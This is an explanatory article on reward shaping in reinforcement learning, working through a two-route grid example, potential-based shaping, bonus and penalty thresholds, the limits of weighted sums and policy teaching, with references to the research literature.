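# Using added reward terms to steer a learned policy toward a preferred but lower-scoring behaviour

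## What does it mean to reward how a task is done?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. The agent may control a robot, a simulated car or a video game character. At each time step, it observes the state of its environment, such as where the robot stands, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A policy can be a small table with one entry per state or a neural network with millions of adjustable weights. Training changes the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

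A single reward matters less than the total over an episode, which is the return. For rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the sixth step adds only about 5.9 to the return. With γ = 1 it adds the full 10. Chance can enter through the environment or the policy, so learning algorithms aim at the expected return, the average over many episodes. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. Several policies can share that position.

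Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, start with a grid in which the agent receives −1 for every move until it reaches a goal. The return is then minus the number of moves, so the optimal policy reaches the goal in the fewest moves on average. In a board game where the reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the probability of winning. Each reward function determines a ranking of all possible policies, and Knox points out that any change to the reward can change that ranking. This is true before any learning takes place and regardless of the learning algorithm.

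A designer who dislikes the highest-scoring policy can add a bonus or a penalty to the reward, in the hope that a different policy will then score highest.

### Two routes to one goal

*Designer-centered reinforcement learning*, a Microsoft blog post about game characters, includes an animation of a robot that has to get around two walls to reach a trophy. With only the task reward, the robot passes too close to the wall. With too much added reward, it swings out too far, and with a better balance it takes a more central path.

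In a smaller version that is easy to work out by hand, only two routes lead to a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, each step gives a reward of −1, and rewards are not discounted. Route A runs along a wall, route B runs through the middle, and the designer prefers B.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 6 | 8 |
| Task return | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Wall cells entered | 5 | 1 |
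| Central cells entered | 0 | 4 |

The sixth cell on route A is the goal. The single wall cell on route B is the doorway just before the goal, and two other cells on that route count as neither wall nor central. The agent may also step back and forth between central cells. Under the task reward this only loses 1 per step, but it becomes a problem if an added term rewards central cells, because the agent can collect that reward repeatedly.

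*Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) includes a grid reward with similar numbers, +10 for entering the goal and −1 for entering any other cell. The last step has no −1 penalty there, so the two routes would return 5 and 3, and the difference between them would stay the same.

That difference is the return gap, the task return that the designer gives up by insisting on the preferred behaviour. Write J(π) for the expected task return of a policy π. The gap is the highest J among all policies minus the highest J among the policies that show the preferred behaviour. Here it is 4 − 2 = 2. The comparison uses the *best* version of the preferred behaviour so that the gap doesn't include losses from poor execution. For example, an agent that takes route B but wastes two steps returns 0,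 which is 4 short of route A. Only 2 of that shortfall comes from the designer's preference. The other 2 comes from poor execution, which better training could remove.

Route B is suboptimal under the task reward, and an agent that learns the task well will end up on route A. But the designer is not wrong to prefer B. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a paper on what rewards can express, allows for the preferences to belong to a designer while a separate agent does the maximising, as is often the case in practice. It also allows for the designer to observe things that the agent does not. The task reward may leave out something that the designer can see.

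Now let the designer train the agent on a combined reward,

combined reward = task reward + w × added term,

where w is a weight. Suppose for the moment that the added term amounts to a lump sum of 3, which the agent collects once, on arrival by route B. Route B now returns 5 and route A still returns 4. Nobody has changed the route, and it still takes eight steps. It is optimal under the combined reward and suboptimal, by 2, under the task reward.

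So the complaint that an agent "behaves suboptimally" can describe two opposite situations. An agent on route B has given up task return exactly as the designer intended. An agent that stays on route A has failed to maximise the reward on which it trained, even though its task score looks better. A chart of task return alone would make the failure look like the success. (How large the bonus has to be when it comes cell by cell, and not as a convenient lump sum, is a question for a later section.)

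### Why designers add terms

Designers often add reward terms only to speed up learning. An agent rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may wander for a long time before it has any reward to learn from. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) credits the researcher Sorg with observing that reward both defines the task and lays the "bread crumbs" by which an agent learns it efficiently. A robotics text, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), suggests rewarding progress toward the goal early in training, then tapering off that reward as the policy improves.

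*IncentRL* (Wu, Kang and Yin, 2026) reports a test of a weak penalty that grows with distance from a target, in a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. After two million training steps, agents trained with the penalty succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 90.5% for agents trained without it. Each figure is a mean over only three training runs, so the results are weak evidence for the size of the benefit. The paper also notes that such a penalty can mislead the agent, which may have to move away from the goal to reach the door.

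A designer with this purpose does not care about distance for its own sake and wants the optimal policy to stay the same. Potential-based shaping, one form of added term, guarantees this under conditions set out in the next section. The word "shaping" is used in different ways, however. Ibrahim and colleagues define it as a change that improves learning without altering the optimal policy. Knox uses it for any extra reward meant to aid learning, and warns that most such rewards come with no guarantee. "Added term" is the safer phrase because it does not imply that the optimal policy stays the same or changes.

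Added terms can also break ties. If route A took eight steps too, both routes would return 2 and the return gap would be zero. Any positive bonus for route B would then make B the only optimal choice, without lowering the task return. Wu and colleagues make the general point that any positive weight on the designer's preference separates policies that do the task equally well but differ in how well they match that preference.

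The harder case is the one in the example, where the designer wants the agent to give up task return. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues, 2026), a project at Sony, describes agents built for this purpose. Their reward has a fixed part for the task and a part for "styles", whose weights a user can change after training. The paper compares a style to an adverb that modifies a verb. In the racing game *Gran Turismo*, a driver who takes care of the tyres is slower. In the combat game *Horizon Forbidden West*, an agent that fights a strong enemy with a weak weapon wins less often. The paper's position is that the user should decide how much performance to trade for style, and it does not treat these losses as defects.

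Wu and colleagues reduce this trade-off to a single decision in a calculation (not an experiment). One action earns a task reward of 0 and matches the designer's preferred outcomes perfectly, so it incurs no penalty. The other earns 1, but its outcomes differ from the preferred ones, so it incurs a penalty of w × log 4, or about 1.39w, where w is the penalty's weight. The combined values are therefore 0 and 1 − 1.39w. Below w ≈ 0.72, the second action is better and the task return is 1. Above that weight, the first action is better and the task return drops to 0. At the threshold, the two tie. No weight makes the best policy give up a little task return for a little conformity, because the problem has no intermediate action.

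They also prove a limit on how much task return is lost. The policy that is best under the combined reward may have a lower task return than the policy that is best at the task, but the difference can't exceed the reduction in weighted penalty. Otherwise, the policy that is best at the task would score higher under the combined reward. A small weight therefore limits the loss, provided that the penalties are bounded and the agent finds the optimum.

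You can't tell from a reward function alone which of these purposes its author had in mind. Knox reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and found added terms of this kind in 13. One term rewards the car for staying close to the centre of its lane, which is a driving version of the two-route example. It may be there to help the car learn to drive, or central driving may be part of what the researchers wanted. Of the eight such papers that Knox and his co-authors examined exhaustively, none stated which rewards defined the task and which were there to help learning, and only two acknowledged using shaping at all.

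Omitting a reward term's purpose matters because the purpose determines what counts as a good result. A policy that sacrifices progress to stay near the lane centre has gone wrong if the lane-centre term was meant only to guide learning, but it may be what the researchers wanted if central driving is a requirement. The agent's training is identical in both cases. In the words of the robotics text, "every reward term creates an incentive", whatever the term's designer intended.

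### What to achieve, and how to achieve it

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, advise designers to use reward to specify what the agent should achieve, not how. For example, a chess program should earn reward for winning and not for taking pieces, or it may find a way to take pieces but lose the game. They say knowledge about good methods belongs elsewhere, such as in the agent's starting policy or its initial value function (its first estimate of the return to expect from each state). Knox quotes very similar advice from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's general textbook on artificial intelligence, and offers his own version: "Specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them."

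His grid world shows two ways to go wrong. If the designer gives a reward of 1 for every move towards the goal and 0 for any other move, without discounting, the agent can increase its return indefinitely by stepping away and coming back, so it has no reason ever to arrive. If moves towards the goal instead receive 0 and all others receive −1, the agent learns the shortest route, but the designer had to know that route to write the reward. If someone moves the goal, or if the designer was mistaken about which moves lead there, the reward trains the wrong behaviour. A reward of −1 for every step avoids both problems. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) makes the objection more broadly, arguing that shaping terms tend to introduce human assumptions about how to do a task into a reward that should describe the outcome.

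I find nothing in this advice that helps a designer who cares about the method itself.

Designers often care about how an agent achieves its goal. Aytemiz, Jacob and Devlin (2021), in *Acting with Style*, argue that the games industry makes little use of reinforcement learning partly because designers cannot specify "not only what goal our agents achieve, but also how they achieve it". They imagine a racing driver who is meant to be reckless, and who would win more races by taking the ideal line but would then be out of character. Ubisoft's *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that it is often easier to specify what to do than how, but that characters in complex games must meet several requirements. Outside games, Capobianco and colleagues mention a cleaning robot that should work quietly because a baby is asleep.

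The designer can remove some of this conflict by asking why the method matters. Shi and Knox, for example, restate "drive smoothly" as "minimize passenger discomfort", which is an outcome. Similarly, if the designer dislikes route A because scraping along the wall damages the robot, the task reward should include that damage. At a repair cost of 1 per wall cell, route A returns 4 − 5 = −1 and route B returns 2 − 1 = 1, so route B is now the better way to do the task. Sutton and Barto suggest a small penalty for jerky motion when a robot arm has to move smoothly as well as fast. Whether smoothness is part of the task or a way of doing it depends on how the designer defines the task.

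A designer cannot always observe the desired outcome during training. If the robot is a game character and route B merely looks right, the outcome is a player's impression, which no sensor in the simulator measures. For such cases, Shi and Knox recommend substituting something earlier in the causal chain. Here the natural substitute is the distance from the wall, so the designer is again rewarding how the agent moves.

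## When does an added term leave the best behaviour unchanged?

A term meant only to speed up learning can change the optimal policy, as Randløv and Alstrøm found in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). Their agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, it received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it. It ended up riding in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

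*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a soccer robot that failed in much the same way. It was rewarded for touching the ball, and it learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate. In lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the same robot touches the ball continually and never tries to score.

The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduce the bicycle problem to a row of four positions with a goal at the end. Reaching the goal earns 100, every other move earns −1, and there is no discounting. If each move in the right direction also earns a bonus of 3, one move forward and one move back together earn (−1 + 3) + (−1) = 1. As in Knox's grid, the agent earns more by repeating these two moves indefinitely than by reaching the goal.

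The agent gets no extra reward for moving forward and back if the added term subtracts exactly as much for the backward move as it added for the forward one. Klassen gives the four positions scores of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and adds the change in score to the reward for each move. Moving forward and back then gives a total reward of (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, the same as with no added term. The general idea in the Brown slides, for undiscounted rewards, is that the added rewards should sum to zero around any closed loop of states.

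### The theorem

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell built a theorem on this idea in 1999. (The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.) The designer first chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The combined reward and the task reward have the same optimal policies, whatever numbers the designer chooses.

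To see why, follow an agent through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the extra rewards with their discounts:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel. So do the two terms in Φ(s₂), and so on down the line, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After N steps only the two ends remain:

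γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The first of these shrinks to zero if the agent continues forever, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Without discounting, the theorem also requires every policy to eventually reach a single end state, which the agent cannot leave and where it earns no further reward. That state must have a potential of zero. In both cases the added rewards sum to −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence where it starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies does not change.

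The same sum works from any state s. If Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, the added term changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action, so the best action is still the best. Klassen points out that this subtraction holds for every policy, not only optimal ones. A policy whose return is 0.5 below the best under the combined reward is therefore also 0.5 below the best under the task reward.

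The designer can therefore choose potentials that make learning easier. Ng and his co-authors suggested using an optimal policy's return from each state, or a rough estimate of it. In one of their grid worlds, each step gave a reward of -1, and a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random one. They estimated the return from each cell as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

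The other half of the theorem concerns added terms that no potential function can produce. *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues, 2015) describes potentials as necessary as well as sufficient for preserving the optimal policies, provided that the designer knows nothing about how the environment behaves. Necessary here means that for any term that depends on the current state, the action and the next state, but that no potential function can produce, there is some environment and task reward for which adding the term changes the optimal policy.

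A sketch without discounting shows how such an environment arises. Suppose an added term totals 3 along one path between two states and 1 along another. No potential function could produce both totals, because each would have to equal the difference between the two states' potentials. If the first path's task return is 1 less than the second's, the second path is better at the task, but the first scores 1 higher under the combined reward.

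A term that is not potential-based can still leave the optimal policy unchanged in some environments. In the two-route example, a bonus of 0.25 for each central cell entered is not potential-based, because the agent could collect it repeatedly by stepping back and forth. But each of those extra steps still lowers the return by 0.75. Route B returns 3 with the bonus and route A still returns 4, so the optimal policy doesn't change. The designer has to work out the returns to know this, whereas a potential-based term would make that calculation unnecessary.

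### A potential on the central cells

Suppose the designer gives each of the four central cells a potential of b and every other cell a potential of zero, and that route B enters the centre on its second step and leaves it on its sixth.

| Step on route B | Potential before and after | Added reward, γ = 1 | Added reward, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (into the centre) | 0, then b | +b | +0.9b |
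| 3, 4 and 5 (within the centre) | b, then b | 0 | −0.1b each |
| 6 (out of the centre) | b, then 0 | −b | −b |
| Discounted total | | 0 | 0 |

Without discounting, an agent on route B receives b on the way in and loses b on the way out, so the route returns 2 + b − b = 2. Route A returns 4, so it is still better by 2, whatever the value of b.

The γ in the formula is easy to overlook. If the designer adds the plain change in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), to a discounted problem, the agent gains b early and loses it later, when it counts for less. With γ = 0.9, the entry adds 0.9b to the return and the exit subtracts only 0.59b, for a net gain of about 0.31b. At this discount, the task returns are about 1.22 for route A and −0.91 for route B, a difference of 2.13. Setting b = 7 gives a net gain of 2.17, which is enough for route B to overtake route A. This designer may want that result, but a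 designer who wanted only faster learning has changed the optimal policy by accident.

The correct formula can never have this effect. **A policy-invariant term cannot make a suboptimal behaviour optimal**, because leaving the optimal policies alone is exactly what policy invariance means. It can't break ties either, as an ordinary bonus for route B can. A designer who wants the agent to prefer route B has to use a term without the guarantee, and then has to check for loops and other unwanted optima by other means. (Microsoft's wall-avoidance experiment did use potential-based shaping for a matter of style, and a later section examines the result.)

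### Potentials as a first guess

Many algorithms keep a table of Q-values, which are running estimates of the return from each action in each state. The designer must choose the table's starting values. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011), a note first released in 2003, compares two such algorithms. One receives potential-based rewards, while the other receives only the task reward but starts with Φ(s) added to every Q-value for state s.

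Wiewiora proves that, given the same experience, both learners change their table entries by the same amounts at every step. When the agent moves from s to s′, the first learner's update contains γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) because the reward contains it. The second learner's update contains the same term because it compares the table entries for s and s′, which already include Φ(s) and Φ(s′). The two tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Common rules for choosing actions depend only on how the actions' values compare, so under these rules both learners choose each action with the same probability. One such rule is ε-greedy, which takes the action with the highest value except for an occasional random one.

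A more intuitive reason for the theorem is that a potential acts like a first guess about which states are good, and an algorithm that learns the true values eventually overwrites that guess. The guess can still matter a great deal before then. Wiewiora warns that an agent whose starting values are too low may take exponentially long to find a goal even once.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) objects that the two methods affect learning equally only under "unrealistically strict conditions", since the proof assumes the same sequence of samples. This objection seems too strong for a table of values, because two learners that choose actions with the same probabilities also gather experience with the same probabilities, even if no two runs match step for step. The objection has more force for neural networks, where a designer can't simply add a chosen number to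 the estimate for one state. Wiewiora advises replacing shaping with starting values only in environments with discrete states, and leaves open whether shaping has some further benefit in continuous ones.

### When the episode ends somewhere else

The proof reduced the sum to two terms, γᴺΦ(s_N) and −Φ(s₀), and relied on the first one vanishing. In practice, training episodes often stop at a time limit or in one of several end states. The agent's actions then affect which state comes last, and so how much γᴺΦ(s_N) adds to its total reward.

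Suppose the episode in the two-route example ends after 20 steps if the agent has not reached the goal. An agent that stays in the central cells until then loses 20 in step penalties, but never has b deducted for leaving the centre. Its return is b − 20, which for b = 25 is 5, more than the 4 from route A. The best policy is now to wander in the centre until time runs out, which is neither what the task requires nor what the designer prefers.

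Grześ solved this problem in 2017, as Forbes and colleagues explain, by setting the potential to zero at the last step of every episode, wherever the agent is. The wandering agent then loses its 25 at that step, and its return is −20. The rule also works when episodes vary in length, but the training code has to treat the final step differently from the others.

### Turning any advice into a potential

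Designers may find it hard to express what they know as a score for each state. "Go right or down", for example, is advice about actions, and is much more naturally written as a reward of 1 for moving right or down. In another 2015 paper, Harutyunyan, Devlin, Vrancx and Nowé proposed a method that would accept any such reward, turn it into a potential automatically and keep the guarantee.

Their method drew on two earlier extensions of the theorem. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan had allowed the potential to depend on the action as well as the state. The leftover −Φ(s, a) then differs between actions, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to its estimates when choosing an action. Devlin and Kudenko had shown that a potential over states can also change over time without affecting the optimal policies.

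The 2015 method combines these by learning the potential during training. A second value function, trained on the advice with its sign reversed, serves as Φ. Once it has settled, Φ(s, a) equals −advice + γΦ(s′, a′) on average. Rearranging gives

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice.

The left-hand side is the added term, so the agent receives, on average, the original advice as its added reward. An arbitrary added reward can change the optimal policy, so some part of the claimed guarantee had to be wrong.

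*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), co-written by Harutyunyan, identifies the error. The original argument was that the agent only has to add back the initial potential, so if the potential starts at zero there is nothing to add. But when the agent chooses an action at a later time t, the telescoping sum starts at t and leaves the potential at t, which is no longer zero. According to Forbes and colleagues, the guarantee therefore covers the first action of a trajectory, while later actions may be suboptimal for the task.

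The original experiments did not reveal this because they did not test whether advice could lead the agent to a worse policy. One used a 20-by-20 grid with the start in the top left corner, the goal in the bottom right, and a reward of 1 for moving right or down. Behboudian and colleagues repeated it and again found that the agent learned faster with good advice than without advice.

They then added the missing term, which restored the guarantee, but good advice no longer made learning any faster. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, makes the slightly more cautious claim that the correction removed much of the benefit in the settings tested.

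Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), uses the advice to bias the agent's choice of actions early in training, without changing the reward, and reduces that bias to zero over time. In their experiments, the agent learned faster with good advice and still reached the optimal policy with misleading advice. An agent trained with PIES and advised to take route B would therefore end up on route A.

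### Bonuses that the agent pays back

Some later methods allow richer bonuses but keep the task's best behaviour unchanged by cancelling the bonuses before the episode ends. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) does this for agents that follow written instructions in BabyAI, a grid world. The agent gets a reward only when it completes an instruction such as "put the red ball next to the green key", which an untrained agent rarely does. ELLA therefore gives a bonus of λ for simpler steps that seem relevant, such as going to the red ball. One trained classifier detects when the agent has completed a simple step, and another learns which steps tend to occur in successful runs.

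In ELLA, the agent can earn the bonus for each simple step only once per episode, so it can't collect more reward by repeating a step, as the bicycle did by riding in circles. If the agent completes the whole instruction, ELLA subtracts all the bonuses from its final reward, adjusted for discounting. With γ = 0.9, for example, ELLA subtracts λ/0.9⁵, or about 1.69λ, on the last step for a bonus of λ received five steps earlier. A successful run therefore has the same return as it would without bonuses.

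Mirchandani and colleagues could have cancelled the bonuses in failed runs too, as Grześ's rule would. They chose not to, because every failed run would then return zero and the agent would have less reason to explore the simple steps. Instead they keep λ small enough that no failed run can beat an optimal one:

λ < γᴴ r_H / n,

where H is the maximum number of steps, r_H is the reward for succeeding at the last possible moment and n is the number of simple instructions. This can be a very tight limit. In one of their tasks H is 128 and n is 36, and success on the last step earns 2, compared with almost 20 for immediate success. Even if we ignore discounting, λ has to stay below about 0.056. The designer can raise the limit by using knowledge about the task, such as how many steps a good policy needs.

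The inequality compares single runs, so the argument applies most directly when an optimal policy always completes the task. If even the best policy sometimes fails, the bonuses the agent keeps from failed runs could change which of two closely scored policies ranks higher.

ELLA learned from fewer samples than an unshaped agent on most of the six tasks, with three training runs per method on each task. It did not help where the simple steps were about as hard as the full task, and it helped only marginally where there were over 1.5 million possible instructions. It also needed 15,000 positive and negative pairs of examples for each type of simple step.

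Forbes and colleagues deal with a different kind of bonus, called intrinsic motivation, which rewards exploration itself, for example when the agent reaches situations it can't yet predict. These bonuses can go wrong. In one experiment, researchers placed a screen showing random images in a maze, and because the images never became predictable, the agent could keep earning the bonus by watching them. A designer can reduce the weight on the bonus until such behaviour stops, but this may also remove the benefit, and it doesn't guarantee in general that the best behaviour stays the same.

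The original theorem doesn't cover these bonuses because they depend on more than the current step. What counts as unpredictable depends on everything the agent has seen, including in earlier episodes. Forbes and colleagues let the potential depend on this whole history, provided it meets a condition at the end of the episode. Their methods, potential-based intrinsic motivation and the more general reward matching, convert an existing bonus into this form. The agent can still earn bonuses during an episode, but its actions can't affect their expected total in a way that changes which policy is best. In two small test environments, the conversion kept agents from settling on a suboptimal policy, and in some cases it sped up training.

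The guarantee holds only if the bonus does not depend on what the agent will do later. This excludes most "empowerment" bonuses, which reward an agent for keeping many future options open.

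## How large must the term be, and which behaviours can no term produce?

A potential-based term can't help a designer who wants route B, so the added term has to change the ranking of policies. If the term is too small, the agent stays on route A. If it is too large, the agent may do something nobody wanted.

### Thresholds on the two routes

Suppose the robot earns a bonus of b each time it enters a central cell. Route B enters four of them, so its return becomes 2 + 4b, while route A's return stays at 4. Route B has the higher return once b exceeds 0.5, the original return gap of 2 divided by the four entries.

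The term can also be too large. Every step subtracts 1 from the return, so an extra step from one central cell to another changes the return by b − 1. When b is above 1, each such step raises the return, so the agent does better by postponing the goal. Without a time limit, it can do this forever, and its return grows without limit. The table shows the best behaviour if the episode stops after 20 steps.

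| Bonus b | Best behaviour | Combined return | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Route A | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | Route B | 5.2 | 2 |
| 2 | Stay in the centre, reach the goal on step 20 | 22 | −10 |
| 4 | Stay in the centre, never reach the goal | 56 | −20 |

With b = 2, the agent spends twelve spare steps in the centre and then reaches the goal just in time. Leaving the centre and finishing takes three steps, which it could instead use to enter three more central cells and earn 3b. When b is above about 3.3, 3b is more than the 10 it earns at the goal, so it never finishes.

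The bonus b therefore works only between 0.5 and 1, and that range depends on the map. If route B had n central cells, b would have to be above 2/n and below 1. With three central cells, the range narrows to between 0.67 and 1. With two, no value works, because b would have to be both above and below 1. Setting b to exactly 1 in that case makes route B tie with route A and with every longer version of itself.

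A penalty of p for each wall cell works over a much wider range of values. Route A enters five wall cells and returns 4 − 5p. Route B enters only the doorway and returns 2 − p, so it is again better when p is above 0.5. The number of central cells makes no difference, and the agent can't gain by repeating moves, because every wall cell it enters lowers its return.

The penalty fails only when not finishing gives a higher return than finishing. Under the 20-step limit, an agent that never goes near the doorway gets a return of −20, and Route B returns less than that once p is above 22. Discounting changes both ends of the range of p that works. With γ = 0.9 and no time limit, wandering forever returns −10, and the penalty works when p is between about 0.6 and 17.

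### The price of a wasted step

The upper limit on the bonus is the return lost by wasting one step. *Numeric Reward Machines* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) derives limits of the same kind for agents that have to visit objects on a grid. The agent earns R when it reaches the target and a smaller reward r whenever it moves closer. There is no step penalty, so only discounting favours reaching the target sooner. Reaching it one step later reduces the value of R by a fraction 1 − γ.

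They first consider two targets in opposite corners of the grid, where every move brings the agent closer to one or the other. The agent can then earn r on every step for as long as it likes. It takes a shortest path only if

r < R(1 − γ).

For R = 1 and γ = 0.9, r has to be below 0.1. With a single target, a step away earns nothing and only the step back earns r. The limit is then about twice as high:

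r < R(1 − γ²)/γ,

or about 0.21 for the same numbers. A more patient agent tolerates much less. With γ = 0.99, the two limits fall to 0.01 and about 0.02.

Levina and colleagues want the shortest path, so they need only an upper limit on the term. The designer who prefers route B also needs a lower limit, and the two limits can conflict.

They also tried a penalty equal to the distance from the current target. They prove that this always leads to a shortest path when there is only one target. But when the agent had to visit object a and then object b, it learned worse behaviour, and they had to raise the final reward from 0 to 10,000 before it found a shortest path. For three objects they raised it to 100,000. They leave the cause to future work. One likely explanation is that an agent standing next to a pays a small penalty on each step, but its penalty jumps to the distance from b when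 it reaches a. It may therefore score higher by never collecting a, much as the robot with a penalty above 22 scores higher by never using the doorway.

All these thresholds require some knowledge of the map. In *Tiered Reward*, Zhou, Sundara Raman and colleagues look for reward sizes that work on any map. In their simplest case, some states are goals, some are obstacles such as lava, and the rest are background. An episode effectively ends at a goal or an obstacle. One policy dominates another if, at every point in time, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and at some point at least one of these probabilities is strictly better. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto-optimal.

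Most people would set the rewards so that lava < background < goal. Zhou and colleagues sampled 1,000 rewards in that order for a well-known textbook grid, and 90.5% of them led to a dominated policy. Their own rule is

r(obstacle) < r/(1 − γ) < r(goal).

The middle quantity is the return from wandering in the background forever. If each background step earns −1 and γ = 0.9, this return is −10, so lava has to be worse than −10 and the goal better. A lava reward of −5 puts the three rewards in the right order but breaks this rule. An agent beside the lava with seven background steps still to walk would lose about 5.2 on the way, so it would do better to jump in.

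Under this rule, the best policy is always Pareto-optimal, whatever the map. But the rule doesn't determine which Pareto-optimal policy is best, and the candidates may include a fast, risky one and a slow, safe one. A designer who wants a particular trade-off still has to calculate how to get it.

### What a fixed weight cannot select

The bonus and the penalty both follow from one inequality. Alongside the expected task return J(π), write S(π) for the expected total of a policy's added term before weighting, which measures how much of the rewarded style the policy shows. Route B is the only best policy under the combined reward if, for every other policy π,

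J(B) + wS(B) > J(π) + wS(π).

A rival with less of the style sets a lower limit on the weight:

w > (J(π) − J(B)) / (S(B) − S(π)).

For route A, this gives (4 − 2)/(4 − 0) = 0.5. A rival with more of the style sets an upper limit:

w < (J(B) − J(π)) / (S(π) − S(B)).

Route B with two extra central steps has a task return of 0 and six central entries, which gives (2 − 0)/(6 − 4) = 1. A weight that selects route B exists only if the highest lower limit is below the lowest upper limit.

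Suppose a designer can choose among three policies, with these scores for task and style:

| Policy | Task | Style | Combined at w = 0.5 | At w = 1 | At w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All task | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| All style | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

The balanced policy beats the first only if the weight is above 6/4 = 1.5, and beats the last only if the weight is below 4/6, or about 0.67. No weight meets both conditions, so the balanced policy never has the highest weighted sum. It is still Pareto-optimal among the three, since neither of the others is better on both scores.

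A designer who gradually raises the weight will see no change until w reaches 1, when the policy jumps from no style to only style. Trying weights closer to 1 will not produce a compromise. In Wu and colleagues' calculation, the jump occurred because the problem had no intermediate action. Here an intermediate policy exists, but its scores are too low for a weighted sum to select it.

If the balanced policy scored (6, 6), any weight between 0.67 and 1.5 would select it. A weight can single out a balanced policy only if that policy lies beyond the straight line between the extremes. An agent that tossed a fair coin between the extremes would average (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both scores, so a reward based on averages would not favour (4, 4). The designer may still prefer (4, 4), because every episode of the coin-tossing agent is either all task or all style, and someone watching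 a game character may want each episode to contain some of both.

The case with only two central cells fails for the same reason. Route A scores (4, 0), route B scores (2, 2), and route B with two extra steps scores (0, 4). These points lie on a straight line, so a weight can at best make route B tie with the other two.

The designer could multiply the two scores of each episode instead of adding them. The three policies would then earn 0, 16 and 0, so the balanced one would score highest. But that reward depends on totals over the whole episode, so it can no longer be split into a separate reward for each step. A later section discusses another option, which is to set a constraint such as a minimum style score.

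### Changing the reward to fit a chosen policy

So far the added term has had a fixed form, and only its weight could change. If the designer can instead set a separate reward for every action in every state, they can produce any deterministic policy, meaning any rule that names one action for each state. They do this by penalizing every other action heavily enough. The balanced policy above would then be easy to select if it is deterministic.

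The drawback, as in Knox's grid, is that the designer must already know the policy and must rewrite the reward if someone moves the goal.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave an exact test in 2000 for whether a policy is optimal under a given reward. They were working on inverse reinforcement learning, in which one observes a policy and looks for a reward that would explain it. For a finite set of states and a reward that depends on the state, a policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

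(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward for each state. P_π gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state under the policy, P_a gives the same probabilities for an agent that always takes action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the expected return from each state under the policy. Multiplying it by P_π or P_a averages that return over the possible next states. The condition therefore means that no single change of action, in any state, would lead to a better next state on average.

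In the two-route example, two tests matter. The one at the start, where the agent could turn towards route A, requires b ≥ 0.5. The one in the centre, where it could step back, requires b ≤ 1.

When the reward is zero everywhere, all policies tie, so every policy passes the test. A designer who wants one policy to be the only best one must therefore make the comparisons between it and its rivals strict. The condition is linear in R, so a policy that is optimal under two different rewards is also optimal under any weighted average of them. The weights that work therefore always form a single unbroken range. If route B is the best policy at weights of 0.6 and 0.9, it is also the best at every weight in between.

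### The cheapest change

Many rewards may make the chosen policy optimal, and a designer may want the one that differs least from the original. In policy teaching, someone changes an agent's reward so that the agent adopts a target policy, while keeping the change as small as possible. The size of the change may matter because a principal has to pay for the added incentives, or because a larger change makes an attacker who secretly tampers with the reward more likely to be discovered.

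Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, measure the size of a reward change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each reward. They also assume that the agent may adopt any deterministic policy whose return is within a small amount ε of the best, so the new reward must put the target ahead by a margin.

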